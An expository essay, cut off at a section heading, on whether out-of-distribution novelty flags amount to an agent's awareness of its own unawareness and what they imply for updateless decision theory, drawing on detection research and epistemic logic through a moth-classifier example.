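# Novelty-detection flags as awareness of unawareness, and what they permit an updateless agent to do

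## Novelty flags, unawareness and updateless agents: the background

A novelty detector works alongside a classifier and signals when an input does not fit what the classifier learned to recognise. Suppose engineers have trained a classifier on photographs of a hundred moth species. Given a photograph of a moth from some other species, the classifier still returns whichever of the hundred names scores highest, because it has no other answers to give. The detector, usually by comparing some score with a threshold, marks the photograph as fitting none of the hundred species. This signal, called a flag, does not name the moth or describe what sort of moth it might be.

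Field biologists already work in roughly this way. For *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi et al., 2025), a benchmark that tests AI models on insect photographs, an entomologist photographed insects at light traps in places such as the Ecuadorian Amazon. Commercial image-recognition tools then searched for a match among known species, and specimens with no species-level match were flagged as potentially novel. "Novel" here means only that the models under test have almost certainly seen few or no labelled pictures of the species, and another expert might well name the animal on sight. A flag therefore indicates how an input relates to one particular system, whatever anybody else knows about it.

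A flag can also err in both directions, by missing something new or by marking something familiar as new. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies insect species that a classifier never met in training but that closely resemble ones it did. Such an insect can lie near the boundary of a known species in the classifier's internal representation. The classifier can then confidently misname it, and a detector may miss the error. The opposite error can arise in the setting of *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), where a system trained on daylight photographs has to recognise familiar animals in night-time infrared images. Those images are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data, but every animal in them belongs to a species the system was trained on.

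A novelty flag is better evidence the less often it appears when nothing is new. Chiranjeevi and colleagues told twelve models to answer "Unknown" whenever they were unsure of a species. Claude 3 Opus abstained on 88 per cent of the novel images, level with the best, but it did not commit to a species on any image of a known one, so its "Unknown" gave a biologist almost no information. GPT-4.1 abstained on only 55 per cent of the novel images but committed to a species on 61 per cent of the known ones.

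### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent that decides what happens to each specimen might have no idea of any moths beyond the hundred species on the list. Given a blurred photograph, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to species 12 and 0.4 to species 40. This is uncertainty, because the agent can conceive of both possibilities but does not know which one holds. A sharper photograph would help it tell which species it is.

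Now the moth from outside the list arrives. The agent assigns its species no probability, not even zero, because it cannot entertain any proposition about that species. This is unawareness, and the set of propositions that an agent can entertain at a given time is its awareness state. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, counts an agent as aware of a possibility in a decision situation if she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this test, a lepidopterist who has momentarily forgotten a familiar species is unaware of it, and so is one who lacks the concept. This is a broad notion of unawareness, but it suits a book about decision-making, since neither person can factor the species in at the moment of choice.

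An agent is aware of its unawareness when it believes, for example, that there is some moth it has not conceived of, but cannot say which. If it were only unsure which known moth it was looking at, it could list the candidates and bet on each. It has no such list for moths it has not conceived of, and it cannot produce one by trying harder. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how people revise their models of cause and effect, explains that if an agent knew which models she was leaving out, she could move a little probability onto them and would no longer be unaware of them. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), an economics paper, a principal designs terms for a better-informed agent and may not have thought of everything that drives the costs. She can be uncertain whether she has considered every dimension of cost, but she cannot know that she missed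 a particular one.

A programmer could add a hundred-and-first answer to the classifier, "none of the above". This kind of hypothesis, called a catch-all, lets the agent assign a probability to the correct answer not being on its list, though how much the agent has conceived of by doing so is debatable.

Awareness growth happens when an agent gains a proposition that it could not entertain before. Suppose an entomologist examines the specimen, describes the species and sends the description back. The list now has a hundred and one entries, and from then on the agent can be uncertain about the new species in the ordinary way. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) gives a simple formal model of awareness growth for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent begins with an "aware domain", a subset of all the states the world can be in. Whenever it reaches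 a state outside the domain, that state joins the domain, so the domain can grow but never shrinks. In this model, the agent becomes aware of a state just by reaching it. The moth agent gets less from its flag, because even with the moth in front of the camera, it can say only that the species is none of the hundred.

Awareness growth differs from ordinary learning. When an agent learns something it had already conceived of, the standard rule is to condition its prior, the set of probabilities it held before making the observations in question. Conditioning means adopting the probabilities it previously held on the supposition that the thing was true. If the agent notices a dark band on the wing, and such bands are common in species 12, then species 12 becomes more probable. But the agent had not conceived of the hundred-and-first species, so it has no earlier probability to work from. In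 *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay on agents that bind themselves to plans before they have thought of everything, Macé, Clifton and Kollin therefore have the agent set a new prior over the larger set of propositions when its awareness grows.

### Policies and updateless agents

A policy is a map from observations to actions, such as "Release any moth on the list; keep any moth that gets a flag, and write to the museum." *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) uses "updateless" for decision theories in which an agent picks its policy before it updates on what it observes. An updateless agent judges all its policies from its prior and follows the best one. It still responds to what it sees, since the policy can prescribe different actions for different observations, but it does not compare the policies again after observing something.

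Usually this makes no difference. The standard case where it does is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an entirely honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

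| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that chooses after seeing the coin looks only at the tails column, where paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent looks at the last column, where paying is better by $4,950, so it pays even though it knows the coin came up tails.

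*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes that an agent must make to get this result. It must evaluate its decision rule instead of the single decision, and it must stop conditioning on its observations. The table shows why the first change alone is not enough. An agent that compares whole policies but conditions on the coin having landed tails gets −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it still refuses.

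Many people find paying absurd, and Nesov grants that it looks absurd after the toss, because the $10,000 belongs to an outcome that did not happen. The usual answer is that anyone who could choose beforehand what sort of person to be would choose to be one who pays. Whether this makes paying rational is still disputed. The story bears on unawareness because you hear of Omega's game only after the toss, so you never held the prior in the table and chose from it. The calculation assumes your earlier self knew about the game, which it did not. This is harmless if your earlier self could have conceived of the game and just had not been told about it, but if it could not have conceived of the game, it is much less clear what the calculation means.

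### Why a predictable agent keeps to its policy

Omega is artificial, but the incentive it creates arises wherever other people can predict how an agent will behave. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a card game as an example. The first player draws a high or a low card at random and may show it. The second player, whose own payoff rewards an honest estimate, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the first player loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card brings *p* to 0, so the first player loses nothing. But a second player who knows that low cards get shown will infer that a hidden card is high, and the first player then loses a full dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs 50 cents on average, while never showing any card keeps *p* at one half and costs 25 cents every time. The better policy requires the first player to hide a low card even though showing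 it would cost nothing in that round.

In Chicken the pressure to abandon a good policy is stronger. Macé and colleagues describe a version in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first and knows in advance how she will respond if it dares or swerves. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, the predictor dares and she gets −1, but if her policy is always to dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. Once a predictor has dared, Alice would do nine points better by swerving. Yet if she would reconsider at that point, the predictor knows it and dares, so the policy of always daring protects her only if she would keep to it even then.

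This does not require perfect prediction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a test on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy p, which ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Always taking the closed box alone earns an average of 10p dollars, and always taking both earns 11 − 10p, so taking the closed box alone earns more when p is above 0.55.

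### Two questions about a flag

All these calculations assume that the agent had considered the relevant possibilities when it chose. Demski and Garrabrant write that updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". They add that a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self does not know enough to make every decision. A novelty flag seems to warn of this gap in the earlier self's knowledge. This raises the questions of whether a flag amounts to awareness of unawareness, and whether it can justify an updateless agent in changing the policy it chose earlier. Research on detectors, unawareness and updateless choice has mostly proceeded separately, and no published work seems to answer both questions together. Any argument that connects them has to rely partly on inference from results obtained for other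 purposes.

A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because an agent may already have planned for finding that it has overlooked something. In the moth example, suppose that the flag does express a belief that there is a species the agent cannot conceive of. The agent still knew when it chose its policy that detectors sometimes go off. This is a foreseen flag, one to which the agent's prior gave a probability, perhaps one photograph in fifty, and for which its policy already prescribed a response. When the agent keeps the specimen and writes to the museum, it acts differently because of the flag, but it is following its policy, not changing it. Steele and Stefánsson make room for such cases by distinguishing whether an agent planned for a learning experience from whether the content was familiar to it, so an agent can plan to learn something that it cannot describe beforehand.

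Awareness of unawareness can also have no effect on what an agent does. In the model of *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, the principal may well suspect that she has missed something, but none of her available actions would address it, and the suspicion never affects her behaviour. A bare flag may likewise leave the moth agent's policy unchanged. To prefer a different policy, the agent needs some possibility under which that policy would do better, and the flag does not supply one.

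The entomologist's description might give the agent grounds to revise its policy. If the entomologist reports that the new moth destroys the crop in the next field, the agent can see that releasing such moths was a mistake and ask which policy it should have adopted at the start had it known that such a moth was possible. Macé and colleagues defend agents that revise on these grounds, and call this open-minded updatelessness. But the agent would have learned the same thing from the description if the detector had never flagged the photograph.

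## How a detector decides to flag, and what the flag reports

### From photograph to flag

A detector computes a single score for each photograph and flags the photograph when the score falls below a threshold. By the usual convention, a high score means the photograph looks familiar. The score comes from either the classifier's own processing or a separate model of what the training photographs look like.

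A neural network that classifies moths first turns a photograph *x* into features, a long list of numbers encoding whatever helped it tell the hundred species apart in training. From the features it computes one number per species, called a logit, and it rescales the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest score is the probability of the species that comes out on top:

s(x) = max_c p(c | x), where p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

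Here z_c is the logit for species *c*. If there were only three species, logits of 5, 2 and 1 would give a score of 0.94, while logits of 2, 1.8 and 1.5 would give 0.41, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the second photograph. Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends only on the differences between them. A moth that fits every species badly can still score 0.94 if it fits one less badly than the rest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score still competes with far more elaborate ones on standard tests.

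A detector can instead measure how far the photograph's features lie from those of the training photographs. The common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

In this formula, e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average list for species *c*, and the matrix Σ describes how features vary around those averages. Dividing by the variation gives an unusual value more weight when that feature varies little in the training photographs. Suppose wingspan is the only feature, the nearest species averages 40 mm, and the standard deviation is 2 mm. A moth of 46 mm is then three standard deviations from the average and scores −9.

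The last option uses no classifier. Engineers train a generative model to estimate how probable each possible photograph is under the training distribution, and the score is the logarithm of that estimate, s(x) = log p(x). *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) describes such a detector as a statistical test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the photograph came from the training distribution, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution. Flagging the photograph means rejecting the null, which does not show which other distribution the photograph came from.

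Engineers can set the threshold using familiar photographs alone. They score a few thousand that the classifier did not train on, and choose a threshold that 95 per cent of them score above. The detector will then flag about 5 per cent of familiar photographs. It is harder to estimate how many novel photographs the detector will miss, because the engineers need a sample of them for testing. Researchers therefore borrow images from another dataset. They often report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random novel one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

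### Open-set recognition

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting all others. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs because it assigns every possible input to a class it knows, even in regions where it has no data.

Suppose a classifier uses only wingspan and is trained on two species, a small one with specimens of 15 to 25 mm and a large one with specimens of 35 to 45 mm. It might learn to assign a moth of *x* millimetres a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 30)/2)) of belonging to the large species. This probability is one half at 30 mm and 0.993 at 40 mm. At 120 mm, far beyond any training specimen, it differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion billion.

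Open space risk puts a number on this fault. "Open space" means the part of the input space that is far from all training examples, and the risk is the share of what the classifier accepts as known that lies there:

R = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as known and 0 where it rejects it. *S* is the whole range under consideration, here 0 to 200 mm, and *O* is the open space, here everything more than 5 mm from the range of either species. The classifier accepts all 200 mm, of which 160 mm is open space, so its risk is 0.8. A system that accepted only moths between 10 and 50 mm would have a risk of zero. The formula uses millimetres instead of numbers of moths because nobody knows how common unknown moths of each size are. A system could also cut its risk by accepting almost nothing, so open-set methods minimise the risk together with the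 error on known classes.

The older reject option lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low. If the wingspan classifier must be at least 90 per cent confident to answer, it declines between about 25.6 and 34.4 mm, where a moth could plausibly be a large member of the small species or a small member of the large one. None of that band is open space. The classifier still assigns the 120 mm moth to a species, and its open space risk rises slightly, to 0.84, because it now answers over less of the familiar range.

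Engineers can also add a background class, trained on things that turn up in the trap but are of no interest, such as leaves and beetles. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other", and then tested it on the remaining classes of an image collection. The network assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the "other" class, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. In practice, a background class covers whatever resembles the examples somebody collected, which is much less than "none of the above".

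In their 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues argue that neither device is enough, because a classifier can be uncertain about a known kind of input and confident about an unknown one. For example, the wingspan classifier is most uncertain at 30 mm, where the moth may well belong to one of its two species, and almost certain at 120 mm, where the moth belongs to neither.

Boult and colleagues credit open-set algorithms with provable bounds on the risk from unknown classes, but judge the existing techniques insufficient, especially for deep networks. One difficulty is that a bound on open space holds only in the space where the algorithm measures distances. For a deep network, this is usually feature space, and a photograph unlike any in the training set can have features very similar to those of the training photographs.

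### What scores from a classifier measure

Li and colleagues argue that a distance score indicates whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, and that a confidence score indicates whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Neither indicates whether the input comes from a different distribution.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to encode what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats.

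The dog example is small and chosen to make the point, so the same researchers also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features, labelled as coming from familiar or unfamiliar images. Even this "oracle" could not cleanly separate the two on the harder test sets. With a much larger network pre-trained on internet-scale data, it still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses. But a working detector has no labelled unfamiliar images to learn from, and in their tests such detectors did worse than the oracle.

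Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to telling familiar and unfamiliar images apart. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a designer would have to know what sort of novelty to expect before choosing features.

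Confidence scores did poorly for the reasons Boult and colleagues had given. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly unsure, even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of new classes poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

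When the confidence threshold was set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, an average of 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed, across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images. Larger networks did better, but on a set of new classes chosen not to overlap with the known ones, the largest network still failed to flag 56 per cent of the images, compared with 83 per cent for one of the smallest.

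The problem also appears in text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96 per cent of sentence pairs like those it had trained on, which covered many genres. When the pairs came only from image captions, a detector using BART's confidence scores failed to flag at least 95 per cent of them at the same kind of threshold. The task had not changed, so BART may still have judged many of these pairs correctly. If it did, failing to flag the change of source may not make the detector worse.

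Li and colleagues found that uncertainty about the classifier's parameters became less useful for detection as they added familiar training data. A detector might track this uncertainty because it ought to be greater for inputs unlike the training data. With enough photographs of the hundred species, the data would determine the parameters almost exactly and leave almost no uncertainty to track, though as many moth species would remain undiscovered as before. The uncertainty is about how to sort things into the hundred species, so it can vanish while unawareness of other species remains.

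No direct rebuttal of Li and colleagues seems to have appeared, though two later papers qualify their argument. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces some bad results to a faulty test. In one benchmark, the "unfamiliar" set included a class the model had trained on, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this explanation as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, which concerns benchmarks without such errors. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which compares detectors on recordings of brain activity, agrees that classifier-based scores pick out inputs the model is unsure about, including familiar ones. But it found that generative models did flag out-of-distribution recordings, and it recommends using both kinds of detector because they guard against different failures.

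### Whether estimating density solves the problem

Li and colleagues are also pessimistic about generative models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is out-of-distribution depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x). A generative model of familiar inputs estimates only the denominator.

They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and +2 the same score, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A very poor model, centred far below 0, gives lower scores to larger numbers, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the highest any score can reach here. Improving the model of familiar inputs can therefore make detection worse.

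Zhang and colleagues attribute a well-known failure of density scores to models estimating the distribution wrongly. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs. Another explanation is that house numbers really do have high density under the distribution of such photographs but occupy so small a region that they never come up. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, however many times they drew. If the familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a perfect model gives every unfamiliar input a density of zero and separates the two groups completely.

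The example from Li and colleagues does not refute this, because its bell curves overlap. Whether familiar and novel inputs overlap depends on what they are. A collection of house numbers shares no images with a collection of animals, but a blurred photograph of a new moth could be pixel for pixel a possible photograph of a known one. Zhang and colleagues prove that when there is such overlap, every test makes some errors, even if the familiar distribution is known exactly. When there is no overlap, small errors in estimating the density can still ruin detection in practice.

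Even with a perfect density model, somebody still has to decide which differences matter. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is on average a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds scores an ordinary dog as a hundred times more novel than an ordinary cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals has no use for that difference and would do better with a coarser model that tracks only "dog" and "cat".

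### Limits on detecting arbitrary unknowns

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, no score computed from a single input can catch every kind of novelty. For any such score, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar one, so the detector flags inputs from both equally often.

For example, with a density score, suppose that a quarter of the training photographs show each of four wing patterns. If a new source produces only the first pattern, every photograph from it still scores log 0.25, and a detector that judges one photograph at a time cannot detect the repetition. Nothing new has appeared, so a museum might not mind the missing flag. With a distance score, though, the inputs that go unflagged can belong to a new class, as the dogs did.

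In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are. If every pair of distributions is possible, no algorithm can do this except in trivial cases, because in some pairs the two distributions overlap.

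Ordinary classification is learnable when the family of candidate classifiers has limited capacity, meaning it cannot label large sets of points in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that limited capacity is not enough to make detection learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. Detection becomes learnable under further conditions, for instance when the familiar data can follow only finitely many distributions and a single classifier comes close to the lowest error on the familiar data and on all the possible unfamiliar distributions at once. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

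Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish learning in which the sample size can be fixed in advance from learning in which the algorithm eventually stops with a good answer, but the amount of data it needs depends on the distribution. The table gives their results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
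|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They lie more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them has no abrupt jumps | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
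| As in the row above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a bounded width |

The basic method behind the positive results accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution that fits the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie more than a distance τ apart, this means accepting any input within τ of a training example and flagging the rest. In the wingspan example, accepting moths between 10 and 50 mm follows this rule with τ set at 5 mm. Such a detector never accepts an unfamiliar input. It flags many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

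The guarantee depends on the assumption about τ, which concerns moths nobody has photographed. The training set contains no unfamiliar moths, so it cannot confirm that every undiscovered species differs from the known ones by at least 5 mm. Anyone who relies on the guarantee is therefore assuming something about possibilities the system cannot describe. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have convenient properties of this kind.

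### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of photographs show a new species, and that the detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 photographs, 100 show a new species, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary photographs. The probability that a flagged photograph shows a new species is therefore 95/590, or about 0.16.

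If only 0.1 per cent of photographs show a new species, the probability falls to about 0.019, with no change in the detector. The general formula, with π for the share of novel inputs, *t* for the share of them that get a flag and *a* for the share of ordinary inputs that get one, is:

P(novel | flag) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)a)

A flag multiplies the odds of novelty by t/a, which is 19 here. That is strong evidence, but when 1 per cent of inputs are novel, it raises the odds only from 1:99 to about 1:5. For a flag to be more likely right than wrong, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate below about 0.96 per cent without losing any detections.

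Most detectors do worse than these figures suggest. At the average miss rate that Li and colleagues report for confidence scores, a flag multiplies the odds of novelty by only 6.7, which raises a 1 per cent chance to about 6 per cent. A system that flags by answering "Unknown" can do even worse. In the benchmark of Chiranjeevi and colleagues, an "Unknown" from GPT-4.1 would raise a 1 per cent chance of novelty to just 1.4 per cent, if every known insect it failed to assign to a species counts as a false alarm.

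A second detector that shares a network with the first also shares that network's weaknesses, so it adds less evidence than an independent one would. If two detectors with the figures above erred independently, a flag from both would multiply the odds by 361 and raise the probability to 0.78. Li and colleagues combined a confidence score with a distance score and found gains for some networks on images of textures, but no clear advantage on the other two sets of unfamiliar images they tried.

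The calculation also needs a value for π, which neither the detector nor its training data can supply. Fang and colleagues list this among the central difficulties of their problem, since a training set without any unfamiliar data can't be used to estimate how common such data will be. An agent has to use its own estimate of how often it meets things outside its list, perhaps based on what entomologists found in earlier samples. Two agents with the same detector but different estimates can see the same flag and reasonably disagree about whether the moth is new.

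### What a flag contains

If the detector flags photograph 4,817, the flag indicates that this particular photograph fits the system's model of familiar inputs poorly, as measured by the detector's score. Whether the photograph shows a new species must be inferred from the flag, the base rate of new species, and the other possible causes of a poor fit.

Several things could have triggered the flag. The photograph may show a species outside the hundred, species 12 in infrared, or species 12 so blurred that it could be species 40. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long et al. (2024) varied how far test images departed from the familiar classes and how much their appearance changed. Most detectors improved markedly as the images moved further from the familiar classes, which is what a biologist would want. But some also tended to treat images as out-of-distribution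 when their appearance had changed a great deal but their class had not.

The score behind the flag also measures how poorly the moth fits the known species, which helps an agent decide which photographs to send to the museum first. It does not otherwise describe the moth, since a huge grey moth and a tiny green one can have the same score. The features contain more detail, and an engineer could have the system report that species 12 is the nearest match. But that would describe the moth only by its resemblance to a listed species, using distinctions the network learned for separating known species.

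In the formal theory, Fang and colleagues likewise assign every out-of-distribution input to one extra class, numbered K + 1 when there are K known classes, because the task does not require telling such inputs apart. The extra class has no wing pattern or food plant, and it does not correspond to any definite number of species. If the detector flags two photographs, the agent cannot tell from the flags alone whether the photographs show one new species, two or none.

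## How logic represents an agent that knows it is unaware of something

Awareness of unawareness is hard to model formally. Economists' usual models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness, and the first models that could represent it had no way to express the thought "there is something I am unaware of".

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Logicians usually model knowledge with possible worlds. Each world settles the truth of every sentence, and an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Under this definition the agent knows far too much, because it knows every tautology and every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, suppose the moth agent has never conceived of species 101, and let *q* be the sentence "the moth belongs to species 101". The agent cannot entertain *q*, but it knows "*q* or not *q*" because that sentence is true in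 every world.

In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern responded by separating what follows from an agent's information from what the agent has in mind. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, a later copy of a paper from 2006, restate the definitions. At each world the agent has an awareness state, here a set of sentences, and there are three operators:

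- Kφ (implicit knowledge): φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible.
- Aφ (awareness): φ belongs to the agent's awareness state.
- Xφ (explicit knowledge): both Kφ and Aφ hold.

The moth agent knows "*q* or not *q*" implicitly but not explicitly, since the sentence lies outside its awareness state.

A modeller can put any sentences into the awareness state, so "aware" could also mean that the agent can work out whether a sentence is true within a given time. When "aware" means able to entertain a sentence, modellers usually add two restrictions. An agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic proposition in it. The agent also has the same awareness state in every world it considers possible, so it is never in doubt about which sentences it is aware of.

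Implicit knowledge is an odd notion. In the survey *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) compares it to Isaac Newton saying he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it. Some writers reply that implicit knowledge is what an agent would know if she became aware of the matter in question. Schipper objects that whatever makes her aware may also change her information.

In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) object to Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness. For example, a geometry exam might ask a student whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. She cannot work out the answer because one of the things she has learned, a theorem about exterior angles, does not come to mind. She still knows the answer implicitly, because it follows from what she has learned, and she is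 aware of it, because the question mentions it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore knows it explicitly. Kubono and Tojo propose a stricter definition, on which explicit knowledge requires both implicit knowledge and awareness, but having both is not always enough. Their change does not affect what comes next, which needs only the principle that explicit knowledge requires awareness.

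### Why a single state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually work with events instead of sentences. They start from a state space Ω, whose states are the ways the world might be, and treat an event as a set of states. The event "the moth has a dark band" is the set of states in which it has one. The complement ¬E contains the states outside E. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E holds, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. Both are events, so K and U can also apply to them. For example, K(U(E)) is the set of states in which she knows that she is unaware of E.

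Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that four conditions that each look reasonable cannot all hold if the agent is ever unaware of anything.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) |
| KU introspection | She never knows that she is unaware of E. | K(U(E)) = ∅ |
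| AU introspection | If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of E. | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) |
| Necessitation | She always knows what is true in every state. | K(Ω) = Ω |

The proof takes any event E and goes as follows:

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. Plausibility holds for every event, including the event U(E). Putting U(E) in place of E gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. Hence ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω).
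4. By necessitation, K(Ω) is the whole of Ω, so its complement ¬K(Ω) is empty.

Joined together, these steps give:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

There is therefore no state in which the agent is unaware of E, whatever E is. She never knows that she is unaware of E, so "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state. By necessitation she knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows this too. But an agent who was unaware of E could not know this.

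Dropping necessitation does not help much. The other three conditions still imply that U(E) lies inside ¬K(Ω), so an agent that is unaware of an event E does not know Ω. Most models of knowledge also assume monotonicity, which means that if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Since every event lies inside Ω, an agent that does not know Ω then knows no event at all, even if it is unaware of only one species of moth.

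Dekel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with Dr Watson. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones. The three possible states are *a* (a human intruder), *b* (a canine intruder) and *c* (no intruder). On a silent night the state is *c*, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and considers all three states possible. He does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he appears to be unaware of {*a*}. This happens only in state *c*, so the event "Watson is unaware of {*a*}" is {*c*}. But Watson never knows {*c*} and always knows that he does not know it, which makes him aware of {*c*}. In this model he is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that he knows he is unaware of something, but not that he is aware of exactly which event it is.

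They trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that every proposition is either true or false in every state, even though the states also represent the possibilities the agent considers. If the moth agent is unaware of species 101, those possibilities should leave open whether the moth belongs to it. The second is that whether an agent knows a proposition depends only on which states the proposition is true in. "The moth belongs to species 12 or it does not" and "the moth belongs to species 101 or it does not" are both true in every state, so the agent must know both or neither.

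Their title may overstate the result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) points out that the proof needs the conditions to hold at every state in the model, and argues that the informal case for them does not show that they do. The abstract also gives a new impossibility theorem, which assumes that an agent who is aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of *p* and of *q*. It describes two notions of awareness that may not satisfy this assumption and might therefore still fit a standard state space. But if awareness means being able to entertain a proposition, the assumption is hard to deny, because nobody can entertain "the moth is brown and belongs to species 101" without being able to entertain each half.

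### Several state spaces of differing richness

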